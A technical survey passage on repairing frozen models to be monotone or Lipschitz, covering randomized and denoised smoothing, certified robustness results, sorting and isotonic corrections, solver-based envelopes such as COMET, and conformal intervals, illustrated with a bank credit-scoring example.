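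If two inputs differ by a in one feature, a cut falls between them in that feature with probability at most a/w. By a union bound over the features, the probability that any cut separates the inputs is at most their ℓ1 distance divided by w. If no cut separates them, both inputs lead to the same lookup. For outputs between 0 and 1, the average is therefore 1/w-Lipschitz in ℓ1 distance.

Because the proof adds probabilities, the shifts of different features need not be independent, and all features can share one shift. If the features take whole-number levels, there are only w different shifts, so w lookups give the exact average. The four-point example from the first section, with outputs 0, 3, 1 and 4, illustrates this with w = 4. The proof allows any fixed choice of output within a block, so each block here uses the output at its lowest level.

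| Blocks | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {0}, {1, 2, 3} | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| {0, 1}, {2, 3} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {0, 1, 2}, {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |

The outputs have a range of 4 and the blocks a width of 4, so the result is 1-Lipschitz.

With ten features and a limit of 0.01 per level, this method needs 100 lookups and has no failure probability, but it replaces each score with an average over inputs up to 50 levels away in every feature. The matching filters of Lange and colleagues leave a good model unchanged, but they are impractical at that limit.

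### Removing the noise before the lookup

The certificates hold for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier still recognizes noisy images, and most pretrained classifiers do not. Results are usually reported as certified accuracy at a given radius, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) applied plain smoothing to ResNet-50, a widely used pretrained classifier, and got a certified accuracy of 4% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% by training the classifier on noisy images, but a frozen model cannot be retrained.

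Denoised smoothing puts a second network, the denoiser, in front of the frozen classifier. The filter adds noise to the image, the denoiser removes as much of it as it can, and the classifier labels the result. The certificate treats the denoiser and classifier as one model, so it requires no separate proof about the denoiser. A poor denoiser lowers p and shrinks the radius, but it cannot make a certificate false.

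Salman and colleagues first train the denoiser to reproduce the original pixels, then fine-tune it so that the classifier gives the cleaned image the same class as the original. Fine-tuning needs gradients from the classifier, which are unavailable with black-box access, so in that case they use other public classifiers as substitutes. This lowers certified accuracy only slightly, from 33% to 31% for ResNet-50 at radius 0.5. The fine-tuned denoiser leaves odd artefacts in the images, yet it gives better certificates than one trained only to restore pixels.

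They also tested the method on four commercial vision services, from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models are secret. They used 100 ImageNet images, with 100 lookups per image, and took the label with the highest confidence as the service's answer. The test was small because every lookup costs money. On all four services, the denoisers gave higher certified accuracy than plain smoothing. With 100 lookups, σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, the largest radius the filter can certify is 0.375, even if the service gives the same label every time.

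Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise of many strengths. The filter selects the diffusion step whose noise matches σ, rescales the noisy image to fit, and runs the model once. Running the model over many small steps gives sharper pictures but tends to add false details that mislead the classifier. A single pass also takes far less computation. The earlier denoisers had to be trained separately for each noise level, which took about two days on four graphics processors for ImageNet, while one diffusion model covers all levels.

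With BEiT, a classifier with 88.6% accuracy, the filter at noise level σ = 0.25 classifies 82.8% of unaltered images correctly and certifies 71.1% at radius 0.5, using 10,000 lookups per image. It certifies none at radius 1.0, which is beyond the limit of 3.2σ, or 0.8. At σ = 1.0, it certifies 42.0% at radius 1.0 and 13.1% at radius 3.0, but classifies only 60.0% of unaltered images correctly. The published figures for different radii come from different noise levels, so a user has to choose one level and can't get the best figure at every radius.

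Carlini and colleagues report a running time of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. At that rate, 10,000 lookups take about four hours on one A100 graphics processor. If the 1.5 seconds covers a whole batch, they take about eight minutes.

### Certified results since 2025

Recent work has raised these numbers mostly by changing the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately, so the cleaned images differ from those on which the classifier was trained. They searched for the noise that causes the most harmful errors and fine-tuned the classifier on the resulting images. They also tested the same classifier without fine-tuning.

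| Certified accuracy on ImageNet, by radius | Weights changed? | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain smoothing (Salman and colleagues) | No | 4% | 0% | 0% | | |
| ResNet-50, denoiser trained on substitutes (Salman and colleagues) | No | 31% | 12% | 4% | | |
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | Yes | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| BEiT large, diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | No | 71% | 54% | 38% | 30% | 13% |
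| BEiT-v2 base, diffusion denoiser (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | No | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 13% |
| BEiT-v2 base, fine-tuned (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | Yes | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The frozen classifier of 2025 beats the one of 2022 only at radius 1.5, by two points. Fine-tuning helps most at large radii, where the denoiser makes the worst errors, and more than doubles certified accuracy at radius 3.0. The 2025 figures come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of up to five percentage points. Someone who can only query the classifier cannot fine-tune it and would have to improve the denoiser instead. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) tries to do this without any training data. It adapts a text-to-image generator as the denoiser, using a few synthetic images from the same generator.

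*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) replaces the single noise level with one chosen for each image. It first uses a smoothed model to choose the noise level σ, then classifies the image with that σ. Each stage has a certified radius, and the final certificate uses the smaller one, within which neither σ nor the class can change. The failure probabilities of the two stages add up, so each stage is allowed half of the total failure probability.

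Choosing σ separately for each image adds about 60% to the running time. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report gains in certified accuracy of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.75 is 20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier variable-noise methods. But the smoothed probabilities can jump wherever the chosen σ changes, so this method provides only a certificate for each image, not a Lipschitz bound over all inputs.

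### The price of smoothing

Smoothing also changes models that need no correction. If f is already L-Lipschitz, then

|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ E|f(x + σz) − f(x)| ≤ Lσ · E‖z‖ ≤ Lσ√d,

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. Its average square is d, so its average is at most √d. Enforcing a slope of L on outputs between 0 and 1 requires σ = 0.4/L, which makes the bound 0.4√d. With seven or more features this is above 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

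Smoothing can change the output that much even when the model already satisfies the limit. For example, a model with ten features might return 0 at one input and rise with slope L in every direction until it reaches 1. Almost all the noisy copies of that input land where the model returns 1 or close to it, so smoothing raises the output there from 0 to about 0.97. Smoothing doesn't change a linear model, because the noise averages to zero.

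Even with a single feature, smoothing can require a lot of noise. The bank's limit of 0.01 per income level requires a σ of 40 levels on a scale of 100. About a third of the lookups then use an income more than 40 levels from the applicant's own, and some of those incomes are off the scale.

Gaussian smoothing also gives weak guarantees for ℓ∞ distance, the largest change in any single pixel value. Changing all d values by the same amount a moves the image a Euclidean distance of a√d. An ImageNet picture usually has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so √d is about 388. A radius of 1.16 therefore covers a change of only 0.003 to every value, which is less than the step between adjacent levels on the 256-level scale.

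Cohen and colleagues note that people can still recognize the content of larger images under more noise, which allows a larger σ and partly makes up for this. Li (2023), in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, disputes the common belief that certificates based on lookups alone must be loose in high dimensions. The optimality proof for σΦ⁻¹(p) does not rule out Li's position, because it assumes that only the classifier's class probabilities at one noise level are known.

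### Why random bit flips do not contradict the lower bound

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) defines smoothing for any noise distribution, not just Gaussian noise. For yes/no features, the filter can flip each feature independently with probability q below 1/2 and average the model's outputs.

Smoothing flips each yes/no feature with probability q. For two inputs that differ in one feature, let A be the average output of f when that feature ends up as "yes", and B the average when it ends up as "no", with random flips in all the others. The smoothed outputs are (1 − q)A + qB and (1 − q)B + qA, so they differ by (1 − 2q)(A − B). If f lies between 0 and r, A and B differ by at most r, so the smoothed function is (1 − 2q)r-Lipschitz. For r = 4, setting q = 0.375 gives a Lipschitz constant of 1.

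Sampling adds error, but because the domain is finite, a single fixed seed can work for every input. With 1,000 features and r = 4, about 2.2 million lookups are enough for a Lipschitz constant of 1.1 on all 2^1000 inputs, for 99.9% of seeds. The number of lookups grows in proportion to the number of features, d, which seems to contradict the lower bounds.

However, the bounds do not apply, because smoothing changes models that are already Lipschitz. For example, when the anchor-point models of Lange and colleagues have 1,000 features, bit-flip smoothing changes 375 features on average, so it almost never queries the model near an anchor point. The smoothed model returns about r/2 everywhere, whether or not the original model was Lipschitz.

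The models in the proof by Awasthi and colleagues have such a wide range of outputs that enforcing a Lipschitz constant of 1 requires flipping each feature with a probability of almost 1/2. An input with all d features then gets the average output of inputs with about half of them, which is close to d/2 instead of d. This error is about 200 times the theorem's error bound.

### Making a model both monotone and Lipschitz

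Averaging a monotone model's outputs over random noise preserves monotonicity. If x ≤ y, then x + σz ≤ y + σz for every z, so the model's output at x + σz is never greater than its output at y + σz, and the averages keep the same order. With a fixed seed, the filter adds the same noise to x and y, so this holds exactly even for a sample of ten lookups. If the filter draws new noise for each query, the estimates can come out in the wrong order.

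Bit flips can reverse the order of two inputs. If x lacks a feature that y has, the same flip gives it to x and takes it from y. The filter can avoid this by leaving each feature unchanged with probability 1 − 2q and otherwise setting it by a coin toss, using the same random choices for every input. For each input, this has the same distribution as flipping features with probability q, but it never reverses the order. A denoiser can also break monotonicity, since it isn't guaranteed to preserve the order of its inputs.

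One way to get both properties is therefore to run a monotone filter first and then smooth its output. The lookup counts of the two steps multiply. For three features, the random-order filter of Gergatsouli and colleagues averages 887 lookups, so smoothing its output with 100 shifted sets of blocks takes about 89,000.

With one constrained feature, the exact repairs from the first section are better. The Lipschitz repair keeps a monotone function f monotone. Suppose that x ≤ x′ and that the minimum for x′ occurs at y′, and let y be the coordinatewise minimum of x and y′. Then f(y) ≤ f(y′), and y is at least as close to x as y′ is to x′, so the repaired output at x is no higher than at x′. In the four-point example, the monotone envelope is 0, 3, 3, 4, and the Lipschitz repair turns it into 0, 1, 2, 3. For 100 income levels, both steps together need at most 100 lookups, and they don't change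 a model that already has both properties.

*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Kitouni, Nolte and Williams, 2023) describes a method that needs no monotone filter. It starts from a function g that falls by at most L when a feature rises by 1, and adds L times the sum of the constrained features. The added term cancels the steepest possible fall, as in the Subset-Extension wrapper of Linder and colleagues. Kitouni and colleagues designed the method for networks whose structure guarantees the Lipschitz bound, but smoothing can supply the bound for a frozen model. This also solves a problem from the first section, where the bank needed a limit on the model's violations to use a similar added term and did not have one.

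In the four-point example, the binary-tree filter of Jha and Raskhodnikova gave 2, 3, 2, 1, which is 1-Lipschitz but falls at the end. Adding x gives 2, 4, 4, 4, because it flattens the steepest permitted fall and doubles the steepest permitted rise. Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so the result is 2L-Lipschitz. The designer has to smooth g to a Lipschitz constant of L/2 first to keep the total within L.

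The added term requires no lookups, but it can outweigh the model's contribution to the score. Suppose the bank uses 100 lookups to smooth a score between 0 and 1 to a slope of 0.01 per level, and wants it to be monotone in ten features with 100 levels each. The added term then ranges from 0 to about 10, while the model contributes at most 1. After rescaling to the original range, about ten elevenths of the scale depends only on the sum of the applicant's levels. The score would be exactly monotone and Lipschitz for any vendor's model, but mainly because the model would have little effect on it.

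## Monotone corrections of fitted predictors, without and with access to the weights

The filters in the previous sections limit how far the corrected function moves from the base model, or at least how steep it is. For a predictor, it matters more whether the correction brings the outputs closer to the truth. If the true relationship is monotone, some simple corrections that need only the model's outputs never increase the model's overall error. Other methods use the weights to enforce monotonicity on continuous features without trying every combination of levels.

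### Sorting the outputs

*Improving Point and Interval Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2008) studies a correction that sorts the outputs. With one feature, the filter queries the model at every level of the feature and assigns the outputs to the levels in ascending order. For the five income bands from the section on monotone filters, the outputs 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7 become 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9.

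Sorting cannot increase the error. Suppose the model returns a at the lower of two levels and b at the higher, with a > b, and the true values are s and t, with s ≤ t. Sorting changes the errors from a − s and b − t to b − s and a − t. The new errors have the same sum as the old ones and lie between them, because a − s is the largest of the four differences and b − t is the smallest. Moving two numbers closer together without changing their sum never increases the total of their absolute values, their squares or any other convex penalty. For squared error, the reduction is exactly 2(a − b)(t − s).

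Suppose the true values for bands 2 and 3 are 0.45 and 0.55. The model's outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 are each off by 0.15, while the sorted outputs are each off by 0.05. With more levels, the filter could sort the whole list by repeatedly swapping out-of-order neighbours, and no swap would increase the total error. This holds for any model, however little data it was fitted to. If the true function is constant, sorting doesn't change the total error, because it only moves the same outputs to different levels.

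The guarantee weights every level equally. Suppose nine times as many applicants fall in band 2 as in band 3, and the true values are 0.55 and 0.6. Sorting lowers the prediction for band 2 from 0.6 to 0.4, so the average error per applicant rises from 0.065 to 0.135. A bank can avoid this by choosing bands that hold equal numbers of applicants.

### Averaging instead of sorting

Isotonic regression is an older correction that returns the monotone sequence with the smallest total squared change from the model's outputs. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, merges neighbouring levels that are out of order, gives them their average, and repeats until no violations are left.

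| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | |
| Sorting | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Isotonic regression also never increases the error when the truth is monotone, and it can give more weight to levels with more applicants. In this example, its result equals the average of Gergatsouli and colleagues' random-order filter over all visiting orders, but the two can differ on other lists.

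Neither correction is always more accurate. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that sorting is better if the true function is steep, and averaging if it is flat. For a single violated pair and squared error, sorting is better when the true values differ by more than half the gap between the model's two outputs. The outputs for bands 2 and 3 are 0.2 apart, so sorting is better if the true values are more than 0.1 apart. Any weighted average of the two corrections is also monotone and never increases the error.

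A lender may have other reasons to choose between sorting and isotonic regression. Sorting keeps the same set of outputs, so with equal bands the share of applicants above any cut-off stays the same. Isotonic regression preserves only the average, and it gives applicants in different bands identical scores. But it changes each score less, so it is easier to defend as a correction of the vendor's model.

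### What sorting costs

Both corrections are deterministic functions of the model, so they need no seed or stored answers. For 100 income levels, they need 100 lookups per applicant. For a continuous feature, Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon's *Improving Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement* (2007) gives an approximation that uses B lookups at points spread evenly or randomly over the feature's range. An applicant whose income is 60% of the way along the range gets the 60th percentile of these outputs. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√B unless the model is extremely steep near that value. As with smoothing a monotone model, the result is exactly monotone even for a small B if the filter uses the same random points for every query.

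With several features, the filter sorts along one feature at a time. A later sort does not undo an earlier one, because if every output in one list is at least as high as its counterpart in another, that remains true after both lists are sorted. But the order of the features can affect the result, as in this example with two levels of income and two lengths of employment.

| | Low income, short employment | Low income, long employment | High income, short employment | High income, long employment |
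|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Income first | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Employment first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average of both | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend averaging the results over the orders, because the averaged result's error is never larger than the mean error of the separate results. A bigger problem is that a single corrected output can depend on every point of the grid, so two features with 100 levels each take 10,000 lookups per applicant. The random-order filter averaged 78 lookups for two features, but it isn't guaranteed to move predictions closer to the truth.

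### Correcting the model along lines through the data

*Prediction Rule Reshaping* (Bonakdarpour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) avoids the full grid by correcting each prediction along a few lines. Suppose a data set contains n applicants. For one applicant and one constrained feature, the method replaces the applicant's value with each of the n values in the data and keeps the other features fixed. This gives a line of n inputs, one of which is the applicant's own. With R constrained features, R lines cross at the applicant, and the method needs about nR lookups instead of n^R.

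The method then finds the values closest to the model's outputs, in squared distance, that never fall along any line. The applicant's score, c, must be the same on every line. The method cuts each line at the applicant and runs isotonic regression on each half. For any candidate c, it lowers fitted values above c to c in the lower halves, and raises fitted values below c to c in the upper halves. The total squared change is convex in c, so its minimum is easy to find. The correction doesn't use true outcomes.

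With one constrained feature, two applicants who differ only in that feature share a line, so their scores are in the right order. The bank must fix the list of levels in advance and round new incomes to those levels, because adding each applicant's own income to the list would give different applicants different lines.

The guarantee is much weaker with two or more constrained features, because the method solves a separate problem for each applicant. In the following example, the method looks up each level once.

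| | Low income, short employment | High income, short employment | Low income, long employment | High income, long employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Both lines through the applicant with low income and short employment are already monotone, so that applicant keeps a score of 0.6. For the applicant with high income and short employment, the output falls from 0.6 to 0.3 along the employment line. The closest solution gives this applicant 0.525, the average of three outputs of 0.6 and one of 0.3. A higher income now lowers the score by 0.075, although the base model gave both applicants the same score. The scores of different applicants can therefore violate the constraint even though it holds along each applicant's own lines.

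Bonakdarpour and colleagues tested the method on random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and also tested a version that changes the trees. Each tree divides the inputs into boxes and returns a constant, called a leaf value, in each box. Wherever a tree splits on a constrained feature, the simpler variant requires every leaf value on the lower side to be at most every leaf value on the higher side. It adjusts the values as little as possible, starting with the lowest splits. An average of monotone trees is monotone, so the corrected forest is guaranteed to be monotone over all inputs. The correction adds no computation at prediction time, but it requires access to the trees and permission to change them.

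| Data set | Constrained features | Measure | Original forest | Black-box method | Adjusted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, 442 patients | Body mass index | Squared error | 3,209 | 3,210 | 3,155 |
| Zillow, 206,820 homes | List price | Percentage error | 2.594% | 2.594% | 2.588% |
| Adult | Four, including education and hours worked | Accuracy | 87.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Spambase, 4,601 emails | Frequency of "george" and "hp" | Accuracy | 95.4% | 95.4% | 95.3% |

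All the differences are well below the standard errors, which are 377 for the diabetes data and over one percentage point for the two classification tasks. The corrections did no measurable harm, but the accuracy figures do not show how many predictions changed or by how much.

### Letting a solver find the envelope

Some frozen models are not secret. A bank may have the weights of a neural network but be unable to change them without repeating a long approval process. Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, use the weights to compute the monotone envelope without looking up every lower input. Their tool from 2020, COMET, solves this problem for each query x:

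maximize f(y), subject to y_i ≤ x_i for every monotone feature i and y_k = x_k for every other feature k.

The filter returns the maximum over the candidates. As the first section showed, raising a feature only adds candidates, so the result is monotone at every input within the features' permitted ranges. COMET can also compute the corresponding lower envelope, which takes a minimum instead.

The method suits ReLU networks, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum s and outputs s if s > 0 and 0 otherwise. COMET gives a solver these two cases as rules for each neuron. Once the solver fixes which neurons have s > 0, the rest of the problem is linear, and standard methods find the maximum for that choice. The solver searches over these choices and always finds the true maximum if it has enough time.

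A network with three neurons can reproduce the four-point example from the first section:

f(x) = 3 · max(0, x) − 5 · max(0, x − 1) + 5 · max(0, x − 2).

The model returns 0, 3, 1 and 4 at inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, and 2.2 at the query 2.4. Between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is above zero, and the output 3y reaches at most 3. Between 1 and 2, the output is 5 − 2y, which falls from 3 to 1. Between 2 and 2.4, it is 3y − 5, which reaches at most 2.2. The filter therefore returns 3, the largest output between 0 and 2.4. It needs no grid or rounding, because it also covers all the values between the levels.

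With several monotone features, the solver must vary them together. Suppose a model returns 0.9 for an applicant with low income and short employment, 0.3 for one with either high income or long employment but not both, and 0.2 for one with both. If the filter searched along each feature separately, an applicant with low income and long employment would get 0.9, but one with high income and long employment would get only 0.3. The joint search gives both of them 0.9.

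COMET reads the weights, so its main limit is computing time rather than the number of lookups. The search can take exponential time in the worst case, but a solver can often rule out large groups of candidates at once, which a filter with access only to outputs cannot do.

### Accuracy and speed of the envelope

Sivaraman and colleagues tested COMET on four standard data sets. They chose whichever of the two envelopes had the lower error on the training data, so the method also needs labelled examples.

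| Data set | Monotone features | Measure | Base model | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG (fuel economy) | Weight | Squared error | 9.33 | 9.19 |
| Auto MPG | Engine displacement | Squared error | 9.33 | 9.63 |
| Boston Housing (prices) | Number of rooms | Squared error | 14.37 | 14.19 |
| Boston Housing | Crime rate | Squared error | 14.37 | 14.02 |
| Heart Disease | Blood pressure and cholesterol | Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
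| Adult (income level) | Capital gain, or hours worked | Accuracy | 84% | 84% |

The squared errors vary by about 2 to 3 between random splits of the data, far more than the envelope changes them. Yet up to half of the Auto MPG examples belonged to a pair that violated monotonicity, and on other data the share reached 98%. Since the errors hardly changed, most of these violations were probably small.

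Unlike sorting and isotonic regression, the envelope can increase the error. A high output at a single input can raise the scores of everyone above that input, even if the input never occurs in practice. For example, the solver might find a peak at an income of almost zero combined with 30 years of steady employment. A bank could restrict the search to realistic inputs, but monotonicity would then need a new proof, because raising a feature might remove candidates as well as add them.

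On Auto MPG, the search added only a few seconds to each prediction. The time grew much more with the size of the network than with the number of monotone features. For a single feature with 100 levels, evaluating a small network 100 times would usually be faster than running the solver. The solver is more useful with many monotone features, where the full grid is too large to evaluate.

COMET also has an optional retraining loop, which adds the pairs that violate monotonicity to the training data with adjusted labels. Retraining reduced violations on test data by 62% on average and lowered the squared errors. But it changes the model, and it doesn't guarantee monotonicity without the envelope.

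The same kind of solver could compute the Lipschitz repair from the first section, which minimizes f(y) + L · d(x, y) over y. For the ℓ1 distance, linear constraints can also express the added term. In the three-neuron example with L = 1, the repaired output at input 2.4 is 1.4, which is the output at input 2 (1) plus the distance between the inputs (0.4). The solver would have to vary every feature the Lipschitz bound covers, so this would often be much slower than computing a monotone envelope in one or two features.

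### Checking the model once

A bank with access to the weights could check whether the model is already monotone before running a solver on every prediction. If it is, the model needs no filter. Checking each feature separately is enough, because any increase in several features can be made one feature at a time.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (September 2026) shows that this check is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, as is certifying robustness. A pair of inputs that violates monotonicity is a short proof that a model fails, but no known method can verify every monotone model in polynomial time.

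The proof of hardness turns a logical formula into a network h that is 0 everywhere if no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and reaches 1 at some input otherwise. A second network adds a feature t between 0 and 1 and returns max(0, h(z) − t). As t rises, the output stays at 0 where h(z) is 0 and falls where h(z) is positive. The second network is therefore monotone (non-decreasing) in t exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast check of monotonicity would also quickly decide whether a formula can be satisfied, which is a famously hard problem in logic.

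Earlier work had established this complexity for ReLU networks. Solvers for robustness can therefore also check monotonicity, after a program has set up two linked copies of the network. For networks with smooth sigmoid activations, the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial conditions holds for all real numbers. This is why many tools, including COMET, handle only piecewise linear networks.

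In the Auto MPG experiment, finding the worst violated pair for one feature took 48.29 minutes. If the envelope adds three seconds per prediction, it adds the same amount of time over about 970 predictions. For a model that scores many thousands of applicants, the check is worth trying first, although the bank still needs a filter if the check fails.

Without access to the weights, one can only test a model for violations of monotonicity. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, train a decision tree to imitate the model and use a solver to propose pairs of inputs to test, but finding no violation does not prove that the model is monotone.

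### Making the model easier to verify

*SMiLE* runs the solver during training instead of at prediction time. It splits the model into a large network that computes internal values and a linear layer that turns them into an output. Between the two, a clipping step keeps each internal value within a lower and an upper bound, which small networks compute from the input. The solver verifies a property without analyzing the large network, by allowing the internal values to be anything within these bounds.

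The first stages of training fit the data and penalize violations. In the last stage, the solver searches for a violated pair, and the method slightly adjusts the small networks and the linear layer to remove it. This repeats until the solver proves that none are left. If the process succeeds, every later prediction takes a single run of the model. Success isn't guaranteed, but the solver can at least give an upper limit on the remaining violations.

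Ignoring the large network is safe but can be too cautious, especially for monotonicity. The search covers all pairs with x ≤ y, including x = y. If the bounds leave any gap between them that affects the output at x, the solver can assign a high internal value to one copy of x and a low one to the other, and report a violation. An exact proof therefore requires the bounds to meet, so the small networks alone determine the output. A property that permits some difference between outputs lets the large network influence the output more.

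The monotonicity experiments covered only nine artificial tasks with one feature, whose target was a straight line plus a sine wave, and the method produced a proof for all nine. A harder test was recognizing the digit zero in images while limiting how much the class score could change when no pixel changed by more than δ. Accuracy on unaltered images was 98.8% for δ = 0.01 and 95.9% for δ = 0.1, compared with 99.6% for an unconstrained network. Predicting and certifying the test images took 0.03 seconds in total.

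This limit is almost a Lipschitz bound. If the score changes by at most ε within distance δ, any longer distance can be divided into steps of at most δ, and the score changes by at most ε in each step. With ε = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the scores of any two images differ by at most 7.5, because no pixel can change by more than 1 and ten steps are enough. But for two nearly identical images the limit is still 0.75, while a Lipschitz bound would shrink to zero with the distance.

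This method is a better choice than COMET when the owner can retrain the network and needs fast predictions. COMET is better for a network that must stay unchanged, because its envelope works for any ReLU network and does not depend on training to produce one that can be proved monotone.

### Lipschitz bounds from the layers

A network can also have a Lipschitz bound by design. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on such networks. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For example, if one layer multiplies distances by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together multiply them by at most 6. For a linear layer and Euclidean distance, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. ReLU has a constant of 1.

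If the whole network is L-Lipschitz and its highest class score exceeds the second highest by m, the predicted class cannot change within a distance of m/(L√2) of the input. With L = 1 and m = 0.5, this radius is about 0.35. This certificate takes a single run of the model and has no sampling error, unlike one from randomized smoothing.

The formula also applies to an ordinary frozen network, but the radius is usually too small to be useful. If each of 20 layers has a Lipschitz constant of 2, L is about a million, and even a lead of 10 gives a radius of only 0.000007. Dividing the scores by L would make the network 1-Lipschitz but shrink the lead by the same factor, leaving the radius unchanged. In an example from Brau and colleagues, the lead of an ordinary image classifier fell from 10.2 to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to be 1-Lipschitz had a certified radius of about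 0.24 on the same image.

Designers can limit the constants in three ways. They can add a training penalty that pushes each weight matrix towards preserving distances, though the matrix may not preserve them exactly. They can use a formula that converts unrestricted parameters into weights that always satisfy the limit. Or they can use a training algorithm that moves only between permitted matrices. All three need a training objective that rewards large leads, because a small constant with tiny leads gives correct but useless certificates. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, doubling the training data raised certified accuracy by about 5%.

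Transformers, the networks behind most language models, do not fit this scheme. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so these layers have no Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs. Researchers have designed replacements for them, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image classifiers.

A guarantee proved for exact real numbers can fail in software because computers round. A common algorithm for the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early underestimates L and overstates the certified radius. Researchers who formally verified one certification program found flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the original program certified 98.42% of test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded. COMET's proof also assumes exact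 arithmetic, so a deployed version would need a check for rounding errors.

### Reducing sensitivity without a proof

Some methods change how a trained network runs without retraining it. In *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) set small values inside the network to zero before they reach certain layers. The threshold at each of these points is a small fraction (1/256 in the main experiment) of the largest value found there in one pass over the training images. The method needs access to the network's internals, but it takes only minutes to set up and adds little computation to each prediction.

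The evidence for it comes from tests against a standard set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, an already robust classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 70.69% to 71.70%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.25% to 93.20%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, accuracy under attack rose from 42.67% to 44.00%.

Chen and colleagues explain the improvement with an "empirical Lipschitz constant", which measures how much a layer amplifies the inputs in an observed data set but doesn't limit how much it amplifies other inputs. The cut-off also creates a jump. With a threshold of 0.01, an internal value of 0.01 becomes 0, while a value just above 0.01 stays the same. Such jumps generally leave the modified network with no Lipschitz constant, as they do for the sampled averages in randomized smoothing.

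## Prediction intervals that contain a monotone function

A bank that can't see the model's weights and can make only a few lookups per applicant could accept a weaker guarantee. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) leaves each score unchanged and puts an interval around it, with the width chosen so that a monotone function fits inside most of the intervals. Setting the width takes two lookups for each of a few hundred past applicants, and each new query then takes one.

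This does not contradict the first section's result on one-lookup filters, because the method never produces a monotone score.

### Testing with two lookups

Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how to tell from a few lookups of a function's values whether the function has a property or is far from having it. A function is ε-far from monotone if every monotone function differs from it on more than a fraction ε of the inputs. A tester needs only a few lookups because it may give either answer for functions that are neither monotone nor ε-far from monotone.

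A proximity-oblivious tester is a single short trial that does not depend on ε. It always accepts a function that has the property, and it rejects an ε-far function with probability at least ρ(ε), called the detection probability. If ρ(ε) is 0.04, then 27 independent trials have at least a two-thirds chance of rejecting an ε-far function at least once.

For the bank, a trial looks up a random applicant's score before and after swapping in the income of another random applicant. It rejects the model if the lower income gets the higher score. With the five income bands from earlier sections, whose outputs are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, four of the 25 possible draws lead to rejection, a rate of 16% if the bands are equally common.

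### From scores to intervals

Overman and colleagues replace the score f(x) with the interval [f(x) − λ⁻, f(x) + λ⁺]. The intervals accommodate monotonicity if some monotone function passes through all of them. The trial now rejects only if the whole interval for the lower income lies above the whole interval for the higher income. With λ⁻ = λ⁺ = 0.1, it never rejects the five-band model.

| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 |
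|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Interval | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Monotone function inside | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

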